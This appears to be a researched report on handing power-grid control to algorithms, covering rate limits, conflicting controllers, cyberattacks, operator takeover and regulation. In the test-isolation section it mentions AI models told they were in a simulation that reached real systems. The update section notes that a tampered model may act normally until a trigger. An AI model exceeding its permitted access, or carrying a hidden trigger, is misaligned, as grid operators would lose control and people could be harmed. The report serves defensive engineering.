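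Limiting how fast an algorithm can change power gives people and monitoring software time to notice a mistake. At 50 MW a minute, an algorithm that moves power in the wrong direction for four minutes creates a 200 MW error. But the limit also slows correct responses, so replacing a lost 1,000 MW power station would take 20 minutes. One solution is to let batteries exceed the limit only when their own measurements show low frequency and they are adding power, or show high frequency and they are absorbing it.

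Small steps can also add up. An algorithm that moves 10 MW every minute has moved 1,200 MW after two hours. A limit on the total change per hour prevents this buildup.

These limits belong in the checker or the equipment, where the algorithm can't change them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend constraints that agents can't override, and say agents shouldn't be able to change their own permissions.

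### When separately sound controllers conflict

Two controllers can each pass every check and still cause a violation together. Line B would be at 96% if A failed. One controller proposes restoring 25 MW of wind, and another proposes discharging a battery in the same area at 25 MW. Each action alone would bring that figure to 98.5%, so separate checkers approve both, but together they would bring it to 101%.

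A single checker for the area can prevent this by handling proposals one at a time and allowing for approved actions whose effects don't yet appear in the measurements. A wind farm can take 45 seconds to respond, and until it does, the measurements still show the room that the first action is about to use.

Controllers can also work against each other without either being faulty, if their targets conflict. A power station is set to hold the local voltage at 412 kilovolts (kV), and a reactor controller is set to connect a reactor whenever voltage exceeds 410 kV. The reactor lowers the voltage, the power station supplies more reactive power to restore it to 412 kV, and the controller connects another reactor. Once two 150-megavar reactors are connected, the voltage looks normal, but the power station has used about 300 megavars of its capacity, leaving that much less to support the voltage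 when a fault makes it drop. Setting the reactor threshold at 416 kV would have avoided the conflict.

Engineers need to run the controllers together in a simulator, including those of neighbouring system operators, because testing each one alone won't find such problems.

### The RAND simulation

In a working paper from the US research institute RAND, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as AI spreads among the companies that use a grid. They adapted an existing mathematical game with two types of player. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators choose how much demand to serve. Each player pursues its own interest, but all of them lose out when production and consumption don't match. At each step, one randomly chosen player may change its decision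 unless its communications have failed. A single score measures how well the whole system performs, and the best possible score is close to zero.

In the main test, players with AI could choose from every possible action, while the others could choose only actions close to their current one. The researchers gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 players of each type and ran each case 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run. When one or three players of each type had AI, the average final score was about −15,000 or −16,000. As more players had AI, more of the runs drifted towards a stable but much worse score of about −4.5 million.

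The cause was the size of the mistakes. Players choose partly at random, so all of them occasionally choose badly. The next player can correct the small mistake of a player limited to small changes, but a player with the full range of actions can make a mistake too large for the others to offset.

Tapia and colleagues did not see the same decline when they gave AI players more frequent decisions, more reliable communications or a better chance of picking the best option. Limiting AI players to small changes also prevented the decline, but a limit on actions can be too tight. Under this one, the system settled at about −970,000, far worse than with a few unrestricted AI players.

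The "grid operators" in RAND's popular summary of its simulations are companies that produce power or serve customers, not control rooms. The summary describes "a working power grid" whose performance declined as more of these companies gained AI, but the model has no lines that can overload and no cascading failures. In the main test, "AI" means only a wider choice of actions, with no improvement in judgment. When the researchers gave every player the full range of actions and made no distinction between players with and without AI, many runs also fell to the poor score.

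The study is weak evidence about what AI would do to a real grid, but it illustrates why limits on the size of actions matter and why a successful trial with three controllers doesn't show how twelve would behave.

### False data, compromised updates and remote access

An attacker who takes over an algorithm gains whatever authority the system operator gave it. The attackers in Poland had enough access to disrupt generation at the farms, according to CERT Polska, but losing all of the farms at once wouldn't have threatened the stability of the Polish grid at the time. An algorithm that controlled many more farms would be a more valuable target. The threat is also well resourced. SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026) reports that the UK and the EU attributed the attack to Russia's security service, the FSB, in July 2026.

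**False data** can mislead an algorithm without any change to its software. The effect resembles that of a faulty meter, but an attacker may alter several readings so that they agree with one another. Checks for a single odd reading are then of little use. Measurements sent by a separate route give better protection, as do limits on the size of the algorithm's actions, which apply whatever the data shows.

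**Compromised updates** can reach many controllers at once. A system operator should confirm where each update came from, install it on one or two controllers first and keep the previous version ready. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend being able to return to a version known to be good. Sharma and Pursiainen note that a tampered model may work normally until a particular signal triggers it. Even after a successful trial, the system therefore still needs limits on what all the controllers can do together.

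Handing over control creates a **remote access** risk that advice mode can avoid. CISA and its partners prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system permanent access to it. A decision-support tool can work this way, but an algorithm that controls equipment has to send commands into the network. The system operator can limit this access by accepting only a few numbers, such as a target output for each farm, and by placing the checker on the grid's side of the connection.

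Ordinary security matters just as much. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* lists changing default passwords among the US lessons from the Polish attack. In April 2026, CISA and other US agencies published a guide to "zero trust" for industrial control systems, an approach that gives no user or device access just for being inside the network (CISA, 2026). The guide covers knowing what equipment is connected, securing suppliers and controlling who has access.

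In December 2025, CISA and its partners advised limiting AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, and wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Models have improved since then, so unreliability is a weaker objection than it was, but false data or stolen access can still make even a very capable model do harm. The guidance is voluntary, and narrow closed-loop control can operate without approval of each action, as NAZA does.

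### Keeping test systems separate

A useful test lets an algorithm make dangerous mistakes, so its actions must not reach real equipment. CISA and its partners recommend starting on test systems, then moving to more realistic equipment outside live operation, and only then to the live system.

Telling the algorithm that it is in a simulation doesn't prevent its commands from reaching real equipment. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that models told they were in a simulation had reached real systems. A grid simulator may use the same equipment names and command formats as the control room, so one wrong network connection could carry a test command to a real breaker.

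The separation therefore has to be in the network. The test system should have no route to live equipment and no working passwords for it. A one-way link can supply the live measurements that shadow mode needs. Before each test, engineers should try to send a command from the test system to a dummy device on the control network, and start the test only if the command fails to arrive.

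## Keeping operators able to take back control

Most fallbacks eventually depend on an operator taking over. This protects the grid only if the operator notices the failure, works out what is happening and carries out the right action before equipment starts to disconnect. An operator who has spent months watching an algorithm do the job may be too slow at all three.

### Why watching makes it harder to step in

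*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains most of the reasons operators struggle to take back control from automated systems. Its argument draws on other people's studies of process plants and aircraft, and later experiments have tested parts of it.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which can be an arbitrary collection of difficult cases. They also give the operator the new task of watching the automation and taking over if it fails.

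Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happened on it. A shift lasts many times longer. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, and somebody still has to notice if the alarm fails, as it did at FirstEnergy in 2003. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

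Even an attentive operator can't check the decisions of an algorithm that compares thousands of switching plans in a few seconds. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the organization running the grid installed the algorithm because it makes better decisions than people do, it's also unclear what standard the operator should use to judge it.

Automation can hide a problem by compensating for it. Suppose a fault makes a power station absorb less and less reactive power during an afternoon, and a controller keeps the voltage at 412 kilovolts by connecting one reactor after another. The operator sees a steady voltage until the controller has no reactors left to connect and the voltage climbs. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems also monitor for unusual changes in what they control. Here, an alert when half the reactors were in use would have given the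 operator time to start another power station.

An operator who takes over also needs an up-to-date picture of the grid. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has been watching an algorithm is in a similar position to one who has just arrived. If the lines can stand an overload for 20 minutes, building that picture could take all of that time.

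Operators' skills also fade. Experienced operators reach a new target smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshoot and then correct. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner again. On a grid, such an operator might cut 200 MW of wind power when 130 MW would be enough, then restore 100 MW and overload the line again. An operator who has to take back control is also probably facing something unusual, which requires more skill than an ordinary day.

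The first operators of an automated system still have the skills they learned by running it manually, but the next generation won't. Staff could therefore take back control well for five years and then get worse at it as these operators retire, even though the software hasn't changed.

### What experiments found

Researchers call people who have lost touch with an automated task "out of the loop". An early experiment on this problem, published in 1995, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. After the system failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions. How much control they had kept while it was working made a large difference.

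Doing part of the work also helps operators take back control. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment with 30 people in which those who had no part in carrying out the actions recovered less well when the automation failed.

According to Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, more automation generally improves results while it works and makes them worse when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. They base this on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

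The meta-analysis used a score called Kendall's tau, which shows how consistently two rankings agree. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, which makes three possible pairs. If people with more automation do worse after a failure in every pair, the score is −1. If this happens in two pairs and the reverse happens in the third, the score is (1 − 2) ÷ 3, or −0.33. The average scores were:

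| As automation increases | Average score | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance when people have to take over | −0.34 | 9 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 | 12 |

The scores show the direction of an effect but not its size. A one-second delay and a ten-minute delay can both score −1, although only the longer one would matter for most congestion problems. A system operator can't use the scores to estimate how long its own operators would need.

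The most striking result was that the score for taking over fell to −0.90 in experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also helps to choose an action. If that holds for grids, the risk could begin before operators hand over any control. Contingency analysis only shows operators what would go wrong, but GridOptions also proposes remedies, so operators who use it every day might already get less practice in finding their own.

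However, the −0.90 figure comes from only two experiments, one of them from *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Most of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students, and only three used experts. The meta-analysis is good evidence that the problem exists, but weak evidence of how severe it would be for trained operators.

Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) tested the pattern with licensed nuclear crews, who worked through realistic procedures in a full simulator with different degrees of automation. The crews' awareness rose with more automation, and the researchers didn't see the expected loss of performance when something failed. They advised designers to be careful about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

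Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test, because a valve in the plant failed while the automation kept working. They also pointed out that each condition had only eight crews and that the awareness test asked which readings were important, not what the readings were. The crews' ratings of their own experience did fit the original pattern. Wickens and colleagues consider it an open question whether the pattern applies to complex work.

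The point about the valve is convincing, and it applies to two situations a grid operator could face. A line might fail while the algorithm keeps working, or the algorithm itself might fail. Automation could help in the first situation and cause trouble in the second, so crews need to practise both.

Other evidence from realistic settings is limited. A complex simulation with expert participants and three realistic levels of automation confirmed some of the laboratory findings (Balfe, *Impact of Automation*). Research on partly automated driving has produced mixed results (Vasta and Biondi, 2025, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*).

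A newer experiment suggests one way to help people notice a failure. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) had 192 people manage simulated air traffic. Some had software that highlighted aircraft on course for a conflict, some had software that resolved the conflicts, and some had both. The automation failed once for each person.

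When the highlighting kept working, people noticed the other software's failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had no highlighting, and the share who missed it was 8 percentage points lower. But when both failed, the share who missed the other software's failure was 15 points higher than with no highlighting. Bowden and colleagues suggest that people relied on the highlighting to tell them where to look.

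The equivalent on a grid would be a display that warns of violations separately from the algorithm. If the display uses the same faulty measurements as the algorithm, operators could be worse off than with no display, which is another reason to give the checking software its own data.

### Over-reliance, lost awareness and lost skill

Operators can be slow to take back control for three reasons, each with its own remedy. They may rely too much on the algorithm and no longer check it properly. They may have lost awareness, so they no longer know the grid's current state. Or they may have lost skill, so they understand the problem but have trouble dealing with it.

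| Problem | Sign in a simulator | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | The operator misses a failure that is visible on the screen | Independent alarms, and practice with failures |
| Lost awareness | The operator notices quickly but needs a long time to find out what is in service and what the algorithm has done | Displays of the algorithm's recent and planned actions, and regular briefings |
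| Lost skill | The operator can describe the problem but chooses slowly, overshoots or forgets steps | Practice in doing the task by hand |

These problems can make each other worse. Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, notes that relying on AI may weaken people's skills, which makes them less able to spot its errors. For example, an operator who no longer works out switching plans may not see what is wrong with a bad one.

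Two remedies for over-reliance can make it worse. One is reminding operators that they are responsible for the result. Macnamara cites research in which people who felt more responsible relied more on an algorithm's decisions. The other is having the algorithm explain itself in more detail, which increases trust and can lead people to accept its errors. An explanation is more useful if it helps the operator find a mistake, for example by listing the lines the algorithm assumes are in service.

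Deliberately causing failures on the live system would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. Practice failures belong in a simulator.

Operators can also trust an algorithm too little. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. If operators take back control from an algorithm that is working well, they add work for themselves and may run the grid worse than it would. A system operator should therefore record when operators take back control unnecessarily, as well as when they do so too late.

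Operators' own opinions aren't enough to show whether they are ready to take back control. In *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, Downes (2025) reports a study in which people using automated driving systems overestimated how aware and ready they were, and recognised hazards more slowly than people driving manually.

Crews should pass or fail a test based on what they do, because testing operators' awareness isn't enough. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate link between awareness and task performance. An operator may know exactly which line is overloaded and still choose the wrong remedy. Awareness scores can help explain why a crew failed.

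### How little is known about grid operators

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory trains and studies operators in a simulated control room. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes training there with staff from four utilities. During the exercises, the trainer asked what had changed on the grid, what state it was in and what would happen next, and rated the answers from 1 to 5.

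The researchers found that operators moved quickly from what they saw to what they would do about it, and considered what might go wrong with the plan, so awareness alone didn't capture how they thought. One operator said they could restore power alone, but that a line from a neighbour would make it quicker. Operators also had trouble managing alarms, especially when they rotated between desks. The researchers suggested using the same terms throughout and linking each alarm to a help file.

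The laboratory's newer work will record which displays operators open after an event, such as the loss of a generator, and compare this with an ideal sequence. Suppose the ideal sequence has five steps, and the operator completes four of them and adds an unnecessary one. The score for content is the number of correct steps divided by the number of correct, extra and missing steps together:

4 ÷ (4 + 1 + 1) = 0.67

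If three of the four correct steps are in the right order relative to one another, the order score is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75.

These scores are useful for finding where a control-room crew lost time, but they would be a poor basis for deciding who passes. An operator who skips a minor display gets the same score as one who never checks whether a repair crew is on the line. There may also be more than one good sequence.

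The exercises measured how operators handle events on a grid. None tested how they cope when they must take back control after an algorithm has run the grid for hours and then stopped.

There is slightly more evidence about what operators think. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports a survey of Nordic grid operators that received 15 replies. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025) gives more detail on what appears to be the same survey, so the two publications shouldn't count as separate evidence.

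All 15 expected highly automated tools to become more common, and 12 thought these would make their work more efficient. Nine were optimistic about them. However, nine were dissatisfied with their current tools, and four were satisfied. Some complained that faults in new tools took too long to fix, or that developers hadn't considered what operators needed.

Several of them raised the problem of taking back control. One asked whether staff would stay practiced in the manual procedures or "forget how to do it without automation." Another expected that operators would mainly step in when the tools fail, and so would need more training for rare events. A third thought operators would mostly learn to fix software faults and understand algorithms, and doubted that they wanted to.

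The Nordic electricity market is moving from one-hour to 15-minute periods, and an operator who balances generation and consumption wrote that people couldn't do the present manual work every 15 minutes. If that is right, operators may be unable to take back the whole job, however well they have practised. They would need a simpler fallback, such as holding more power in reserve and making fewer adjustments until the algorithm is working again.

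Svensson also interviewed 18 people from research, industry and control rooms, nine of whom had worked as operators. One interviewee from a transmission system operator pointed out that operators now get much of their training on the job, because they still make the decisions. Once a computer makes them, the system operator will have to provide that training separately.

Fifteen replies is a very small sample, in which each person accounts for almost 7 percentage points. The response rate is unknown because the system operators wouldn't disclose how many operators they employ, and the people who answered may have had stronger opinions than those who didn't. Above all, the survey measured attitudes, and someone who worries about losing a skill may still have it.

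The nuclear industry has more research to draw on. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a research programme that includes three large experiments on common control-room tasks, with both novices and people with operating experience. System operators could pool their simulator results in a similar way, since few have enough crews to learn much from their own results.

### How nuclear power and aviation judge smaller crews

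After handing control to algorithms, a system operator may also be tempted to put fewer people on shift. Nuclear and aviation regulators have both had to decide whether better automation justifies a smaller crew, and so far they have reached different conclusions.

NuScale, a US company that designs small reactors, wanted to run up to 12 of them from one control room. The NRC's staffing rules didn't cover such a plant, so NuScale had to justify the number of operators itself. It began with a task analysis, which lists what the crew has to do, how long each task takes and which tasks could coincide. It then tested crews in a simulator on demanding events, including problems at several reactors at once, and checked whether they completed the necessary actions in time with a manageable workload. The NRC first accepted six licensed operators for 12 reactors, then three in 2021.

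A system operator could apply the same method to the worst hour rather than the average one, such as a storm during which two algorithms stop, a neighbouring control room phones for help and a line trips. Suppose the tasks in that hour add up to 150 minutes of work. Two operators have 120 minutes, so a plan that relies on two can be ruled out without a simulator test. Three have 180 minutes, but they might still fail if most of the work falls in the first 15 minutes.

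NuScale's conclusion about crew size doesn't apply to power grids. Its reactors are designed to shut down and cool themselves without operator action, so the plant can reach a safe state even if the crew is slow to respond. A grid has no such safe state, because shutting it down causes the blackout that operators are trying to prevent. Bainbridge makes the same distinction between a plant that can be stopped and an aircraft, which someone has to keep flying.

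Aviation has been more cautious. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. In 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency published its research and concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls, at least with today's cockpits. Its concerns included a pilot falling asleep or becoming ill, the loss of a second person to catch mistakes, and the time a resting colleague needs to become fully alert.

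Most of these concerns apply to a control room at night. If an algorithm does the routine work and the system operator cuts the shift from two people to one, nobody is there to notice that the remaining person has misread an alarm or dozed off. A colleague on call needs time to arrive and understand the situation. If that takes 40 minutes and the first emergency must be dealt with within 20, the colleague will be too late to help with it.

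Unlike an aircraft in flight, a control room can transfer work to another site or bring in more staff before a storm. A system operator might therefore justify a smaller crew on a quiet night if it can show that a second control room can take over in time. It would also have to test that transfer, including with the usual communications out of service.

### Keeping skills in use

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. On a grid, the benefit would depend on how often a given task comes up.

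Suppose 15 operators share 300 congestion problems a year, or 20 each. An algorithm takes over 95% of them, which leaves each operator with one a year, probably an unusually difficult one. If operators take the whole task back for one day in ten, they handle about 44 problems a year, or three each. That is still far below 20, so most of their practice has to take place in a simulator.

If the algorithm runs in shadow mode on days of manual control, the system operator also gets a fresh comparison between the algorithm's decisions and the operators'. However, the operators may relieve congestion more slowly or at higher cost than the algorithm would. The system operator should choose days when a mistake would do little harm, but if it always picks quiet days, the operators will get no practice with difficult problems.

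Simulators also have limits. A simple one can teach a crew how power flows respond to switching, but practising for a fast-moving emergency requires one in which the grid changes while the crew works. No simulator can be programmed with faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies rather than specific responses for extreme situations. For example, a crew could practise finding out which measurements it can still trust, with different ones failing each time.

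This training costs money, and the need for it is less obvious when an algorithm works very well. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most investment in training. A system operator that counts the staff time saved by a handover should subtract the cost of this training.

### A test of whether operators can take over

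To test whether its crews can take over, a system operator can make the algorithm fail without warning in a simulator. The system operator measures how long a crew takes to notice the failure and how long it then takes to carry out a correct action, and compares the total with the time available.

**1. Types of failure.** In some sessions, the algorithm should stop completely. In others, it should keep running but give bad orders or respond to false measurements. Some sessions should include failures in several areas at once. Others should have a line or power station fail while the algorithm keeps working, because the crew has to be able to tell an equipment failure from a failure of the algorithm.

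**2. The session should feel like a normal shift.** A crew that knows the algorithm will fail within 20 minutes will watch it closely, so its response is weak evidence of how it would behave on a quiet night. Sessions should last at least two hours, the failure should come at an unpredictable time, and some sessions should have no failure. The crew should also handle its usual phone calls and paperwork.

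**3. The clock starts when the failure begins.** If it starts when an alarm sounds, the test leaves out the time before anyone knew there was a problem. Observers record when the crew first questions the algorithm's actions and when the crew sends an order that would solve the problem. Engineers then check in the simulator that the order restores N-1 security.

**4. The pass mark should be based on the grid's physical limits.** Suppose a line can carry its overload for 20 minutes. Wind farms take about a minute to respond, so the order has to go out by minute 19. The system operator keeps another four minutes in reserve, in case a breaker fails or nobody answers the phone at a power station, which makes the pass mark 15 minutes. As with shadow mode, the system operator should set it before the test starts.

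Here are invented results for five crews:

| Crew | Notices after | Acts after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 9 minutes | Pass |
| 2 | 2 minutes | 12 minutes | Pass |
| 3 | 11 minutes | 18 minutes | Fail, because it noticed too late |
| 4 | 1 minute | 17 minutes | Fail, because it took too long after noticing |
| 5 | 1 minute | 7 minutes | Fail, because the action was wrong |

The five crews took an average of 12.6 minutes to act, well within the pass mark, but three of them failed. The system operator should therefore count passes and failures instead of averaging the times.

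The failures also call for different responses. Crew 3 may have relied too much on the algorithm, or the alarm may have been too easy to miss. Crew 4 noticed at once, so it lacked either awareness of the grid's state or skill. To find out which, the trainer can brief the crew fully on the state of the grid and then give it a similar problem. If it now acts within six minutes, it mainly needs better displays, and otherwise it needs more practice. The trainer needs to ask Crew 5 why its action seemed sensible, since other crews may believe the same thing.

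The number of sessions a system operator needs depends on how much protection it claims. Suppose its safety case assumes that operators would rescue the grid in at least nine out of ten failures of the algorithm. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 29 sessions if the operators succeed in all of them, or 46 if they fail once. Eight crews doing four sessions each would make 32, but repeated sessions with the same crew are weaker evidence than sessions with different crews.

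Overestimating how often operators can rescue the grid can hide a serious risk. If the algorithm fails dangerously once a year and operators rescue nine cases in ten, the grid is in serious trouble about once in ten years. If they rescue only two in five, as in the table, that happens about once every 20 months.

The test needs repeating, perhaps every year and after any major change to the algorithm, because a crew that passed while manual work was fresh may fail three years later. New operators who have never done the job by hand deserve particular attention. If they fail while their older colleagues pass, the system operator may lose the ability to take back control when those colleagues retire.

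When crews fail, the system operator can try to give them more time. It could load the lines less heavily, so that a failure causes a smaller overload that the grid can withstand for longer. It could also prepare a simple first response. Bainbridge suggests using thoroughly practised actions to "buy time", and on a grid this could be a single command that cuts half of an area's wind output. The command may cut 70 MW more than a careful solution would, but an operator can send it within a minute or two and then look for a better remedy.

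None of this helps when a failure develops within seconds, as the last stage of the Iberian collapse did. For such cases, Bainbridge advises installing a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and not building the process if that isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For a grid, this would mean not handing control to the algorithm, or first changing how the grid runs so that a failure of the algorithm can't do so much damage so quickly.

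If no crew can pass, the ability of humans to take back control cannot count as a safeguard. A system operator may still want someone watching, because a person might spot a slower problem or help with the recovery. But its safety case has to hold without that person, relying only on the automatic fallback, the limits on what the algorithm can do and the grid's spare capacity.

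## Who may authorise a handover and who answers for it

Once the tests, limits and fallback are ready, somebody has to decide whether they are good enough to let an algorithm act on the grid. In most places the system operator can largely decide this itself, because grid operating rules rarely mention AI. The people who wrote them had in mind trained operators and automatic equipment with fixed settings, not controllers that learn their behaviour.

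### North American rules for operators and automatic schemes

NERC's mandatory standards require certified operators in the control-room positions that keep the transmission grid reliable. NERC defines an "operating instruction" as a command from operating personnel. Power plants must follow these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

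This definition leaves a gap. If a certified operator accepts an algorithm's plan and sends it to a plant, the plant has received an operating instruction. But if the algorithm sends the same order by itself, the plant's duty to obey is less clear, unless a contract or market rule covers automatic signals. A system operator should close that gap before a handover, so that plant staff don't question during an emergency whether they have to follow the algorithm.

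NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in 2024, but it isn't binding. The mandatory standards now in preparation cover data centres and other large computer sites, not AI that runs the grid. According to POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, told NERC in July to file them by the end of the year. FERC is concerned that these sites can change their demand almost instantly.

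The best North American model for authorising a controller is an older standard, PRC-012-2, which covers remedial action schemes. FERC approved it in 2017, and FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* gives its purpose as preventing such schemes from adding unacceptable risks to the grid. The owner of a scheme can't authorise it alone. Under the text in NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the process works like this:

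1. The owner describes the scheme to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees a wide area of the grid. The description includes what triggers the scheme, what it does and which studies support it.
2. The coordinator reviews the scheme within four months, or on another agreed schedule, and reports any problems.
3. The owner resolves every problem and gets the coordinator's approval before the scheme enters service.
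4. Each time the scheme acts, or fails to act when it should, the owner has 120 days to help work out whether it behaved as designed and whether it did any harm.
5. If there is a deficiency, the owner has six months to submit a plan to correct it.
6. At least every five years, the organisation responsible for longer-term planning studies the scheme again, including whether it conflicts with other schemes. The owner also has to test it at least every six years, or every 12 if a failure couldn't contribute to a cascade or similar collapse.

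The five-yearly study covers both kinds of failure. If one faulty component sets off the scheme by mistake, the grid must remain stable, without cascading, and keep equipment and voltages within their limits. If one component fails when the scheme should act, the grid must still meet the performance requirements for the event the scheme was built to handle.

The example scheme disconnects 150 MW of wind if line A fails. If it triggers falsely, the grid loses 150 MW while both lines are working, which it can easily absorb. But if the scheme doesn't act when line A fails, line B is left at 112% of its limit, so the owner would need a second communication link if a single broken one could stop the scheme. This test is much more useful than a regional misoperation rate because it applies to one scheme and its particular consequences.

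However, PRC-012-2 does not cover every automatic controller. NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme excludes AGC, as well as controllers that switch shunt reactors to regulate voltage where an operator would otherwise do it by hand. Reactor switching is the best candidate for a new handover, yet a North American system operator could automate it without this review, even with a controller trained by machine learning.

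### Could the same procedure cover a controller that learns?

An owner needs fresh approval for a scheme that it has "functionally modified", a term that includes any change to the scheme's logic beyond correcting existing errors. With a written rule, it is usually clear whether a change is a correction or a modification. If a threshold meant to be 415 kilovolts was entered as 451, changing it to 415 corrects an error, while changing it to 410 is a modification.

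Retraining can be both a correction and a wider change to the controller. Suppose a learned controller keeps cutting the wrong wind farm on cold mornings, and its developers correct the error by retraining it on records of those mornings. The retraining also changes thousands of numbers inside the controller, so it may now behave differently on hot afternoons. An owner in a hurry could argue that the retraining needs no approval because it corrected an error.

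Treating every retraining as a modification would be safer, but the review is too slow for that. If developers retrain the controller every three months and each review takes four months, a new version will be ready before the coordinator has finished reviewing the last one.

Allowing 120 days to analyse each operation is reasonable for a remedial action scheme, which may act once in several years. But a controller that decides every five minutes makes 34,560 decisions in that time. The standard would have to specify which ones to investigate, such as every action that the runtime check blocked, every violation of a grid limit and a random sample of the rest. The five-year interval between studies is also long, given that solar capacity on Enedis's low-voltage lines doubled in three years.

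The failure tests carry over much better. A reviewer could treat the learned algorithm as one component that may malfunction, and assume it gives the worst order its limits allow. If it can cut no more than 150 MW and the grid can safely lose 1,000 MW, a false action is tolerable whatever the algorithm has learned. The reviewer would then assume the algorithm does nothing when it is needed, and check whether the fallback copes.

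This suggests a practical way to adapt PRC-012-2. The coordinator would fully review the controller's limits, runtime check and fallback, which don't change when developers retrain the controller. The coordinator would approve retraining in advance, provided each new version passes an agreed set of tests that the developers haven't seen. Any change to what the controller can measure or do would still need a full review.

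### When grid software is "high-risk" in the EU

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest rules for permitted systems to those it classes as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen describe a safety component as one whose failure may endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the service. The duties they list for high-risk systems include documentation, robustness, monitoring after the system enters service and incident reporting.

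Some grid software is hard to classify under the Act. A reactor controller that only follows rules written by people isn't AI under the Act. A learned controller that prevents dangerous overloads is probably a safety component, but one that picks the cheapest batteries probably isn't, because a poor choice mainly wastes money.

A learned replacement for AGC is harder to classify. Its failure would be dangerous, but the Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure without being necessary for it to function. A large grid can't function for long without something that restores frequency. The Act also exempts some software that only prepares material for a person to assess and poses no significant risk, which might cover an advisory tool like GridOptions. A handover could therefore move an algorithm into the high-risk class even if its code stayed the same.

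Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

None of this requires an operator to approve each action, and Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation. Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, but there is no such rule for electricity.

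Article 14 also assumes that stopping the system can halt it in a safe state. A grid has no such state, so the stop button has to start the fallback. The button is also little protection if the operator has only seconds to press it, particularly since people who mostly watch automation tend to notice its failures late.

The Act deals with retraining better than PRC-012-2 does. A developer can make certain changes later without a new assessment if it defined them in advance and included them in the original one. But for AI in electricity supply, the developer carries out that assessment itself, with no outside body involved. PRC-012-2 has the independent reviewer that the Act needs, but it has no good rule for retraining.

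These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to uses that the Act lists by purpose, including electricity supply, so it covers a control-room algorithm. The August 2028 date applies to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, such as lifts. A system operator ordering a controller now should still write the required logs and documentation into the contract, because they are hard to add to finished software.

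### Britain and New York are still gathering information

In 2025, Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, published guidance on the ethical use of AI. It describes good practice in governance, risk management and staff skills, but does not add to energy companies' legal duties.

The British government has also appointed an AI Champion for clean energy, Lucy Yu, to review the use of AI in electricity networks. Her *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026) draws on around 80 survey responses, four roundtables and more than 40 interviews. It finds that uncertainty about testing, monitoring and accountability slows adoption, and that companies may refuse a tool even when the technology is ready.

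Yu also found that the benefits of AI often spread across the whole system, while one company bears the costs and risks. Suppose a congestion controller would save British customers £10 million a year. The network company that installs it would keep £1 million of that, but expects penalties and claims for failures to average £2 million a year. The company would refuse to install it, even though the country would gain. Clearer rules on who answers for failures could therefore speed up good handovers as well as prevent bad ones.

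Yu describes several possibilities, including letting some grid functions run automatically within defined parameters, which the plan calls neither mature nor commonplace anywhere in the world. That description fits AI that runs large parts of a grid, but it is too broad for automation in general, because NAZA already works this way in France. Yu left detailed recommendations to a full review due in summer 2026, with a government strategy to follow by the end of the year.

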